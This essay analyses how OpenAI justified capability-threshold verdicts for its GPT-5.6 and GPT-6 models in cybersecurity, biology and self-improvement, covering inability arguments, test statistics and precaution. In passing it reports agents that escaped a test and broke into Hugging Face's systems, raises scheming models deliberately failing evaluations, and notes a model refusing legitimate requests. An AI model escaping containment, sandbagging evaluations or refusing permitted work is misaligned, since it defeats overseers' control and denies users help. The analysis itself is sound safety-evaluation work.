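| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package | Critical | Correlation of 0.600 | Expert guidance | 0.529 |
| Picking the protein that binds to a target | Critical | 30% | Survey of 20 experts and staff judgement | 7.6% |
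| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | Critical | Beats a free design tool 90% of the time | Survey of 20 experts and staff judgement | 13.7% |

Scores on three of the four High tests were above the line, so OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High as a precaution. It said laboratory studies might still change this conclusion. No score on the Critical tests was above the line, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat any of the models as Critical. In both cases it also considered outside testing and attacks by experts. It did not specify how many scores would have to be above the line for the verdict to change.

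OpenAI's lines for a High rating don't look especially low. A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", yet OpenAI set the line on three of the tests at the 80th percentile of specialists. A novice could learn a great deal from an average specialist, so a model might deserve a High rating while scoring below all three lines. The 80th percentile of 12 people also depends on the best two or three of them, so a different 12 could easily have produced a different line.

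The Critical lines are also uncertain, but GPT-5.6 scored so far below them on two of the tests that this hardly matters. A score of 7.6% against a line of 30% leaves plenty of room for error in the line, while 0.529 against 0.600 leaves much less. A verdict of "below" doesn't convey how much doubt remains. When OpenAI later placed the GPT-6.2 models below Critical in biology, for example, Mowshowitz doubted that they deserved a Critical rating but was "not so confident that they don't".

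OpenAI gives fewer such lines in the other two categories. The GPT-5.6 card refers to a High threshold for the hacking puzzles but gives no numerical line for VulnLMP, the long search for flaws in real software that was OpenAI's main evidence about Critical. The card's written account of the self-improvement tests contains no indicative thresholds. Without a line, the scores alone don't determine the verdict, so the developer has to argue that the model's failures show it lacks the dangerous capability.

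### The inability argument

Researchers developing safety cases have worked out what such an argument needs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattack and draws on earlier work on safety cases in nuclear power and aviation.

*Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard form of the inability argument. The claim is that an AI system is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome, even if its developer published it and removed every restriction. To support this, a red team of experts who think like attackers lists the strategies that users or the system itself could follow to do harm. The team then designs proxy tasks to stand in for those strategies. A system that can't do the proxy tasks should also be unable to carry out the strategies.

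The developer then trains the system on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails. This is convincing only if the training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. The system must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it. The red team also has to be about as good as the real users at finding harmful strategies, because no proxy task will cover a strategy the team missed.

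*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, which divides the claim into several "capability red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them. OpenAI's thresholds fit this structure well. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

An inability argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on safeguards if the model is too weak to do harm. A developer that concedes the model has a dangerous ability has to argue instead that the model can't use it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a control argument. In its example, the developer has to claim that restrictions hold the system back, that nobody will modify it to escape them, and that nobody will steal its weights. Any of these claims could become false after release.

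The same paper counts a model's trained refusals as an internal limit on what it can do. This is too generous for judging a capability threshold, because a user may talk the model out of refusing and someone who steals the model can train the refusals away, but neither can as easily give it a skill it never had. To separate refusals from capability, OpenAI aims to test versions that almost never refuse.

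An inability argument is supposed to hold even if the model wants to do harm, but the evidence for it usually comes from tests that only work if the model tries to do well. This is a problem when the concern is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes using capability evaluations to argue about how likely a scheming system would be to cause harm, although such a system has the most reason to fail those evaluations deliberately. The paper notes that a developer could in theory avoid this problem by arguing inability from an understanding of the system itself, but developers typically rely on tests.

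It also warns against arguing that a system is harmless because it lacks some tool or access. As systems become more autonomous, they may obtain the missing access themselves. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a developer rules out a risk because the model has no internet connection, that conclusion is only as reliable as the barrier between the model and the internet.

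### The case that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical

OpenAI didn't present its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol as a safety case, but the system card contains most of the parts. Arranged as an inability argument, they look like this:

1. OpenAI's tests cover both ways of reaching Critical in cybersecurity, which are building zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened systems and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets.
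2. A model capable of either would have succeeded on those tests.
3. OpenAI brought out nearly everything Sol could do.
4. Sol failed by a wide enough margin that better elicitation would not have changed the result.

If all four premises are true, Sol was below Critical. The standard form doesn't include the last premise and only requires that the model fail. That premise is necessary here because OpenAI regards its own results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

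#### Whether the tests covered both routes

The only test OpenAI lists under Critical is VulnLMP, which concerns exploits. OpenAI lists no test designed to find out whether Sol could devise and carry out a novel attack.

The evidence about novel attacks is indirect. AISI, the UK institute, tested Sol on two simulated networks, and Sol never completed the better defended one. Irregular found that Sol had trouble organising an attack. These results are some evidence against novel attacks, because a model that struggles with standard attacks probably can't invent and execute new ones. But a new strategy may work because it avoids the step at which the standard attack fails. Sol got to within two steps of the end of the better defended network three times, so a new strategy would have had few steps left to avoid.

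Coverage of exploits was better, though VulnLMP used only software whose source code was available to the model. Many critical systems, including industrial controllers, run on closed software. Having the source code makes the search easier, so failure in VulnLMP suggests that Sol would also fail against closed software of similar quality. Irregular's tests helped fill the gap by including phones, routers and other off-the-shelf products.

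#### Whether a Critical model would have succeeded

A Critical model must be able to break into "many" hardened systems, but not all of them, so it could fail on any particular browser. The number of targets tested therefore matters. Suppose a Critical model can build a severe exploit for 30% of hardened software projects. If it were tested on 5 randomly chosen projects, it would fail on all of them 17% of the time (0.7⁵). With 15 projects, that would happen less than 1% of the time. OpenAI did not disclose how many projects it used.

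The premise is stronger on severity. The Critical threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", so a model that can't build the most severe ones falls below this part of the threshold, however many lesser flaws it exploits. OpenAI probably used this reasoning to reconcile its verdict with Irregular's finding that Sol had discovered serious, previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a mobile operating system. But OpenAI doesn't explain where critical severity begins, so readers can't tell how close those flaws came to it.

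#### Whether OpenAI brought out Sol's full ability

OpenAI gave Sol far more time and computing power in VulnLMP than most tests allow. But *Safety Cases* requires a model to fail even after fine-tuning on the task, for example with human demonstrations, and OpenAI's description of VulnLMP mentions no fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning would have been especially informative because OpenAI attributed Sol's failure mainly to poor judgement. Training on records of how experienced exploit developers work might have taught Sol some of the judgement it lacked. If Sol had still failed after that training, OpenAI's argument would have been much stronger.

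OpenAI can fairly reply that customers can't retrain Sol in this way. But this reply assumes that nobody steals the weights, so part of the inability argument becomes a control argument. The assumption was reasonably safe for Sol, because its High rating in cybersecurity already required strong protection against theft.

#### Whether Sol failed by a wide margin

The card is least clear about how far Sol falls below the threshold. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more skill Sol would have needed to turn its limited control over hardened programs into a complete exploit chain. Sol gained control through at least one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program, so a single model update was enough to advance one stage of exploitation.

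OpenAI also limited its claim, writing that Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity "in any of the tested software projects in standard configurations". This leaves open whether Sol succeeded against a weakened configuration. Astra later succeeded against a browser in a weakened configuration, and needed only 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Any such successes by Sol would have been near misses that OpenAI should have reported.

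A published scale would show how far a model falls below the threshold. OpenAI could divide VulnLMP into steps that a program can verify, as ExploitBench does, and announce in advance that a model that gets within, say, three steps of full control might be Critical. The group would then have a cutoff that a model could reach before building a complete exploit.

When OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, it still described Sol as High. The announcement shows that the gap between Sol and the threshold was no larger than the improvement from one flagship model to the next. The verdict on Sol could still have been correct, because Astra is a stronger model.

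#### How far the verdict extends

OpenAI also applied the verdict on Sol to GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, because they are smaller and did worse on tests such as OpenAI's hacking puzzles. This is a sensible way to save effort if models rank in roughly the same order on different tests, but they don't always. Terra scored highest of the three on the multiple-choice biology test, though OpenAI thinks that test may be saturated and small differences on it may be due to chance. Luna is also cheaper than Sol, so an attacker could let it make more attempts for the same money. Neither the changes in ranking nor Luna's lower price is likely to matter much for a task that Sol failed completely.

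The verdict also has to remain true after release, as elicitation methods improve, but OpenAI set no expiry date for it. Repeating VulnLMP after six months, with the best scaffolds then available, would show whether the verdict still held.

The evidence makes it likely that Sol couldn't build the most severe exploits by itself in July 2026, at least with resources similar to those OpenAI used. The argument that Sol couldn't carry out novel attacks is much weaker, because it depends on an inference from simulations that Sol nearly completed.

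#### Why a finding of Critical is easier to support

The later verdict on Astra needed a simpler argument, because OpenAI could point to complete exploit chains that Astra had built. Once a model has done something, its developer doesn't have to prove that the tests were thorough or that the model was trying hard enough. OpenAI still had to make a judgement, because Astra had succeeded against a few systems and the threshold refers to "many". It based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. Since Astra had clearly shown the ability, anyone who disagreed with the verdict would have to dispute the meaning of the threshold.

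### What a run of failures can prove

Counting failures is a surprisingly weak way to prove inability. If a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

GPT-5.6 Sol failed all nine of Irregular's Elite challenges that it attempted. If those nine were a fair sample, this gives an upper bound of 28% on the share of similar challenges it would solve, so the result is compatible with a model that could solve more than a quarter of them. The bound applies to a share of challenges because each attempt was at a different challenge. GPT-5.5 failed all 12 that it attempted, which gives a bound of 22%. This bound is lower only because GPT-5.5 attempted three more challenges.

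A tester needs 59 failures and no successes to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 failures and no successes to bring it down to 1%. Even a 5% success rate is not safe if an attacker can keep trying, since 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that an attacker who makes *m* attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding. The success rate *p* must then be low enough that (1 − *p*)^*m* is at least 0.95. The tester's *n* failures have to rule out any higher rate, so (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05 at that limit. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

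*n*/*m* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.

The tester therefore needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker will make. For an attacker who makes 20 attempts, the tester needs nearly 1,170. Collecting that many is feasible for a puzzle that takes a few minutes, but not for a search that takes several days and a lot of computing power.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a model fails because it doesn't understand a particular defence, it will probably fail for the same reason every time. Extra attempts then help the attacker less than the formula predicts. The tester also learns less from them, because 59 failures against one defence are weak evidence of how the model would do against another.

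### How much a pass should reassure

How much confidence a passed test should give also depends on how likely the model was to be over the threshold before the test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are over the threshold, and a test correctly passes 720 of the 800 below it (90%). If the test misses one in ten of the models over the threshold, it passes 20 of them, so 20 of the 740 models that pass (3%) are over the threshold. If it misses half, 100 of the 820 that pass (12%) are over the threshold.

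The table repeats this calculation for different starting points. The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for a real model.

| Chance before the test that the model is over the line | Chance after a pass, if the test misses 1 dangerous model in 10 | Chance after a pass, if the test misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 20% | 3% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |

The same test is therefore less reassuring as models get closer to the threshold. When models were far weaker, a developer could rely on a mediocre test because the model was almost certainly below the threshold. It is much harder to defend the verdict that GPT-6.2 Sol is below High for self-improvement this way. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released alongside Sol, had reached High, so a careful reviewer would have thought there was a substantial chance that Sol had too, even before seeing its test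 results. Unless the tests rarely miss a model at High, a result below High would still have left considerable doubt.

OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", but it publishes no estimate of either. Precision is the share of flagged models that are over a threshold, and recall is the share of models over the threshold that a test flags. Recall matters more for showing that a model is below the threshold, but it is unknown how often OpenAI's tests miss a dangerous model.

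Recall is hard to estimate when no model is known to be over the threshold. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has had such a model since September, when it rated Astra Critical. It can now run Astra through VulnLMP with the same scaffold and computing power that Sol had in July. Astra should produce a complete exploit. If it doesn't, the test can miss a Critical model, and Sol's failure is weaker evidence than it seemed that Sol is below the threshold. One success wouldn't establish the miss rate, but it would show that the test can detect a Critical model.

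Using several tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. In the example of 1,000 models, two tests might each miss half of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, 50 dangerous models and 648 harmless ones pass both, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls from 12% with one test to 7% with both. If the tests make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 12%.

Tests by the same company can easily share mistakes. If OpenAI's staff don't know how to get the best out of a new model, its scores may be too low on every test they run, and together those scores will look like strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Irregular used its own scaffold to test Sol, so its results are better evidence than another internal test would have been.

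## Deciding when the evidence is thin

Developers release models too often to test each one as thoroughly as OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, and even thorough tests can be inconclusive. In either case, a developer can apply its conclusion about a related model, or treat the new model as having reached the threshold until it has better evidence. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and judged it to be below Critical largely because it performed like GPT-5.6 Sol.

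### The "plausible chance" test

OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated release only if the release has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't already address. OpenAI gives four examples of covered releases:

- every frontier model it plans to release to the public
- any agent, including one for internal use, that substantially advances what AI can do
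- an existing model that OpenAI offers in a significantly new way, for example by publishing its weights
- a minor update or distilled model whose abilities rise unexpectedly

A distilled model is a smaller one that a developer trains on a larger model's outputs.

The last example is circular because the framework requires tests only if an update's abilities rose unexpectedly, and OpenAI has to test the update to find that out. The company often runs a few quick tests anyway. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

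OpenAI doesn't define "plausible", which matters because small chances add up over many releases. Suppose the company treats a model as below a threshold when it thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is over it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten such models is over the threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of roughly one release every three weeks, ten releases take about seven months. The chances for closely related models aren't independent, so the probability would probably be lower, but it would still be well above 5%.

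### How OpenAI dismissed High for GPT-5.1

The clearest use of this test is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025). In a single sentence covering both cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that tests of "near-final checkpoints" indicated that the GPT-5.1 models, like the GPT-5 models before them, had no plausible chance of reaching High in either category. It didn't name the tests, give any scores, or mention tests of the final checkpoints.

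The comparison with GPT-5 is weak evidence, because an older model's limits don't show what its successor can do. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored almost three times as high on OpenAI's hacking puzzles as GPT-5 had in August. OpenAI judged that Codex-Max was below the High threshold in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross it "in the near future".

Even so, GPT-5.1 was probably below High. OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.2 imply that Codex-Max scored about 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. If Codex-Max was below High, GPT-5.1 very likely was too. OpenAI could have made a much better argument by comparing the two models.

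It's also unclear whether OpenAI was entitled to use the "plausible chance" test. If GPT-5.1 was a frontier model, the framework covered it automatically, and the Safety Advisory Group should have received a full report on its capabilities. If it was a minor update to GPT-5, the framework covered it only if its capabilities had increased unexpectedly. OpenAI called the new models "the next iteration" of GPT-5, which fits either description.

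OpenAI used the same phrase about GPT-5.2 in December, less than three months before its first High designation in cybersecurity.

### Carrying a verdict from a larger model to a smaller one

If a developer has found that a model falls below a threshold, it can use that finding to justify the same conclusion about a weaker model. If the stronger model can't carry out an attack, and the weaker model can't do anything the stronger one can't, then the weaker model can't carry out the attack either. The developer has to support the second premise with tests, because a smaller model isn't always worse at everything.

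OpenAI's framework ordinarily exempts distilled, fine-tuned and quantised versions of a model below the High threshold from additional safety measures. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, which can hardly add capabilities, and distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original. But developers often fine-tune a model to add a skill. If OpenAI fine-tuned a model on thousands of successful exploits, it should not assume that the original's cybersecurity classification still applies.

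The rule also covers only models below High, so it doesn't address how OpenAI classified the smaller Terra and Luna in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be High but below Critical, and it extended that verdict to the two smaller models because they scored lower.

OpenAI went further in biology with GPT-6 Luna, which it released in September 2026. It skipped its Critical biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the High ones. But the High tests are about fixing laboratory procedures, while the Critical tests are about predicting how proteins and viruses behave, and a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-6 Sol on the High test about troubleshooting virology experiments, but Sol did slightly better at predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells.

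Refusals may also have lowered Luna's scores, since OpenAI warned elsewhere in the same document that Luna tends to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The table of Luna's biology scores doesn't show whether OpenAI adjusted for this. Luna is probably still below Critical, since GPT-6 Sol is the stronger model and stayed below all four Critical warning levels. Testing a helpful-only version of Luna would have shown its capabilities without the effect of refusals.

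### How OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol below Critical

OpenAI ran its automated cybersecurity tests on GPT-6 Sol and Luna and compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no clear improvement in GPT-6 Sol, and Luna did worse. The Safety Advisory Group decided this was enough to place both models below Critical.

By then OpenAI could also compare them with a model it had rated Critical:

| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
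|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks using known browser flaws | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Private ExploitBench: flaws made public from June to August 2026 | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench: attacks on software similar to OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Sandbox Bench is the most relevant of these to the Critical threshold. OpenAI built it from programs like those it uses internally to run code, read files and filter network traffic, and all but one of its flaws were previously unknown. Sol broke into one target and Astra into ten, a difference too large to be due to chance. Their scores are much closer on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks models may have seen some of that benchmark's flaws in training.

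The comparison with Astra supports the verdict on GPT-6 Sol better than the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical mainly because of VulnLMP, a long search for flaws in real software. OpenAI retired that test when it released Astra. In explaining its verdict on GPT-6 Sol, it cited only automated tests and described no comparable search. So if VulnLMP missed something in GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing a new model with GPT-5.6 Sol would repeat the mistake.

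Whether the two Sols perform alike also depends on how much output they may produce. On ExploitGym, which requires complete attacks, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same amount of output. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum, 30.3% against 22.1%, but used far more output. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore get more from GPT-6 Sol. This small advantage wouldn't bring GPT-6 Sol close to Astra, so OpenAI's verdict looks right.

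The self-improvement verdict on GPT-6 Sol and Luna is easier to justify because they scored slightly lower on the debugging test than their predecessors, which OpenAI had already placed below High.

### When a relative's verdict is a poor guide

Inheriting a rating from a well-tested related model works best when the new model is weaker, takes the same tests under the same conditions, and falls far short of the threshold. The August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna come close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI gave them the same ratings as the July versions, and the scores it published for Sol had barely changed.

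A developer that compares each model only with the one just before it can miss gains that add up over several models. Suppose the warning level on a test is 80, a thoroughly tested model scores 60, and the developer considers a gain of five points too small to matter. After four such gains, the newest model is at the warning level. The developer can catch this build-up by comparing each model with the last one that went through the full set of tests, because the measured gap then grows until it is large enough to require new tests.

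Capabilities can also jump within months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported such a jump in hacking-puzzle scores over three months, so even a recent judgment that a model falls below a threshold can be out of date.

New tools can change what a model achieves while its weights stay the same. In late September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, handles recurring work, and can pass tasks to other agents. On 3 September, OpenAI had found Astra to be below High for self-improvement, partly because of its score on the debugging test. But the High threshold describes an assistant as useful as a good research engineer, and engineers are useful in large part because they can keep a project going for weeks. A dot could therefore help researchers more than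 Astra did in the original tests. OpenAI focused its additional tests on the risks of proactive, long-running work, such as whether an outsider could hijack a dot with a malicious email, and those tests don't measure how much a dot would speed up research.

When the margin is narrow, applying an earlier model's verdict to its successor is risky even if the update is small. Astra may have been only one or two solved bugs short of its warning level on the debugging test, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High two and a half months later. If OpenAI had carried over the September verdict, it would have misclassified GPT-6.2 Astra.

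The developer also has to choose which existing model to compare the new one with. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the model scored 15 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of professional computer work and matched GPT-6 Astra. The test includes tasks such as turning architectural drawings into a 3D model, so it is weak evidence of hacking ability, but it shows that a newer, cheaper model can be much closer to the flagship than to the older model whose name it shares. GPT-5.6 Terra is below Critical in cybersecurity and Astra is not, so if OpenAI classified GPT-6.1 Terra by its similarity to another model, the result would depend on which model OpenAI chose.

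Extra computing power raises the same problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version of that model. If the ordinary version is below a threshold, developers still can't safely assume the same of a version that does better on hard problems.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High designation in cybersecurity

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. This reversed its approach to GPT-5.2 two months earlier, when it considered failures on simulated networks sufficient grounds to place the model below High.

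The trend was probably as important as any single result. The puzzle scores had almost tripled in the second half of 2025. OpenAI had predicted in November that its models would soon cross the threshold, and in December it had begun planning as though each new model might do so. A reviewer who expected a model to cross the threshold within months had good reason to doubt a result just below it. The safeguards OpenAI adopted for this release later became the subject of a legal complaint.

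Once OpenAI had built safeguards for one model, it could use them for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Those safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT-5.6 models followed in July, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September.

These later models in effect inherited a precaution, which is much safer than inheriting a rule-out because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of missing ones. But the label is then less informative about what a model can do. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna as High in cybersecurity although the model completed none of the challenges on the private version of ExploitBench. It gives the same label to GPT-6 Sol, which scored nearly twice as high as Luna on several tests.

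### GPT-6 Astra's move to Critical

OpenAI's precaution over Astra began with a few days of tests in early August. Together with expert assessments, these led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical. OpenAI announced this the next day, before it had finished testing the model. Its position then changed in under four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | Evidence it had published | What it did |
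|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | A description of strong early results, without scores | Paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Astra may meet Critical | Still no scores | Kept many tasks and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Complete attacks on a browser and an operating system, and a perfect ExploitBench score | Announced limited access to advanced cyber abilities |
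| 3 September | Astra meets Critical | Full system card, with Irregular's results | Released Astra with added monitoring |

The stricter controls of 7 August included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

The framework did not clearly require OpenAI to act this early. It commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and a developer may be unable to rule out a crossing without thinking it likely. Once a model has reached Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt all further development of it until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's response was less drastic than that, since it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls.

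#### What the later tests added

By September, OpenAI had seen Astra use the ability it had earlier been unable to rule out. It described two complete attacks that Astra had built without expert guidance. One escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. The other started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of the operating system.

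Irregular's tests on real phones, databases and other products showed a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). One of the flaws Astra found let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once and Sol solved 6. Astra's average success rate on these scenarios was 59%, more than twice Sol's. Each success cost about a third as much, assuming the same price per token for both models.

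OpenAI rates Astra Critical, but Astra avoided detection only 52% of the time in Irregular's simpler challenges and solved none of the seven that Irregular rated Elite. Failing the Elite challenges therefore doesn't show that a model is below the Critical threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every Elite challenge in July, and that result is now weaker evidence that it was below Critical than it might have seemed.

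Sol's score on these tests also rose, from 19 of 197 in July to 34 of 226 in September. The increase may reflect changes in the challenges rather than in Sol.

#### What the precaution achieved

If OpenAI had waited for the September evidence before tightening its controls, its staff would have worked with Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. That summer, other OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a similar failure could have done more damage.

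OpenAI lifted the restrictions as it completed its safeguards, without waiting to resolve its doubts about Astra. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI therefore paused work most strictly when it was least sure about the model, and resumed just as it became sure. This is reasonable if the new safeguards work, since they are meant to make a dangerous model safe to develop. The Critical rating itself changed less than one might expect, because by 1 September OpenAI had already done much of what the rating would have required.

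### What precaution costs

OpenAI's caution required computing power for monitoring, and the company said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the paused work was on safety and alignment, and OpenAI moved that work to the new systems first.

Testing safeguards also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for ways around the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models. That would take about 80 years on a single A100, the Nvidia chip OpenAI uses as its unit.

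Customers are also worse off, security workers most of all. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders use these to decide which flaws to fix first. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Sol completed 90%. The figures for Astra were 2.4% and 92%. A defender who can't join the programme therefore loses almost all of this help, and if the model is below the threshold, the public gains little from the restriction.

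Precaution appears to obstruct legitimate work much less in biology. On OpenAI's test of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 1% and Astra about 2%. The people affected are mostly those who work with dangerous organisms, and OpenAI has a separate access programme for them.

OpenAI can reduce these drawbacks by gathering better evidence, but it has less reason to do so once the safeguards are in place. It has said that laboratory studies might show that GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't need to count as High in biology. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to pay for such a study if the results could let it remove safeguards from a useful product. But if it would keep the safeguards anyway, it would gain little from the study, and a precautionary designation could last indefinitely.

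### Who should bear the burden of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. OpenAI's framework sets a higher standard for showing that safeguards work than for showing that a model doesn't need them. To recommend releasing a High model, the Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" that the model's safeguards are sufficient. To find that a model is below High, the group only needs to see that the model's scores stayed under the warning levels.

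OpenAI is stricter in its internal monitoring. If a monitor flags a serious security violation and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to stop the work. Staff who want the work to continue have to show that it is safe.

There is a good case for applying the same rule to capability verdicts. The developer has the model, the test results and the computing power, so it can gather evidence far more easily than anyone else. It also profits from a verdict that the model is below the threshold, while a mistake would mostly harm outsiders. Since tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, a developer that gets the benefit of the doubt has less reason to test thoroughly.

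The case against this rule is that nobody can fully prove that a model can't do something. Ruling out a small chance of success can take more than a thousand failed attempts, and someone may later find a better scaffold. If any remaining doubt counted as proof of danger, developers would have to restrict every capable model, including many that help defenders. They might also write narrower thresholds, which would make it easier to show that a model falls below them but would protect people less.

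Requiring proof that a model is dangerous avoids needless restrictions, but in cybersecurity the proof may come too late. The most convincing proof is a complete attack on a real system, and by the time a developer has seen one, the model may have been dangerous for weeks. Outsiders who suspect a problem usually can't supply the proof, because they don't have the developer's access to the model before release.

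A developer can instead let the standard depend on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model is over the threshold, *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and *L* the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. Precaution costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and going without it costs *pL*. Precaution is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

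If the loss would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. But a developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss itself would save money by waiting until the probability reached 1/3. This gap is the strongest reason not to let a developer's own interests set the standard, and it would exist even if the developer estimated every probability honestly.

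Nobody knows *p* or *L* precisely, but sometimes a rough estimate of *C* is enough to decide. GPT-6.2 Sol is rated Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI must already apply the security controls that a High rating for self-improvement would require. *C* is therefore close to zero, and even a small chance that Sol is at High would justify treating it as High. OpenAI could still publish Sol's scores and state that it had not shown the model to be High. It already distinguishes in biology between treating a model as High and finding that it is.

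## How outsiders can check the verdict

In a system card, the developer describes tests that it mostly chose and ran itself. Outsiders can compare this account with the findings of organisations that have had access to the model or the developer, and with documents the developer must publish or submit by law. Both checks are still limited, because most outside evaluators report how a model performed and leave the developer to decide whether it has reached the threshold, and the laws mostly hold developers to thresholds they wrote themselves.

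### Tests before release

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early checkpoints since GPT-4, and says their work supplements its own evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. It named the UK's AISI, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular).

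AISI and Irregular run cyber tests on a model and report their results and conclusions to OpenAI. AISI, for example, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack small company networks with weak security. OpenAI then had to decide what this meant for its own thresholds, which refer to hardened targets. Apollo's tests for deception and sandbagging help readers decide whether to trust a low score, though they don't measure hacking or research ability. METR came closest to checking a verdict when it judged that Sol fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it gave no opinion on the High threshold.

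Apollo Research no longer considers this kind of testing enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An outside test of the final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened earlier in development.

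Self-improvement verdicts are especially hard to check from outside. OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps the company's researchers, and a tester who has only the model can't observe that.

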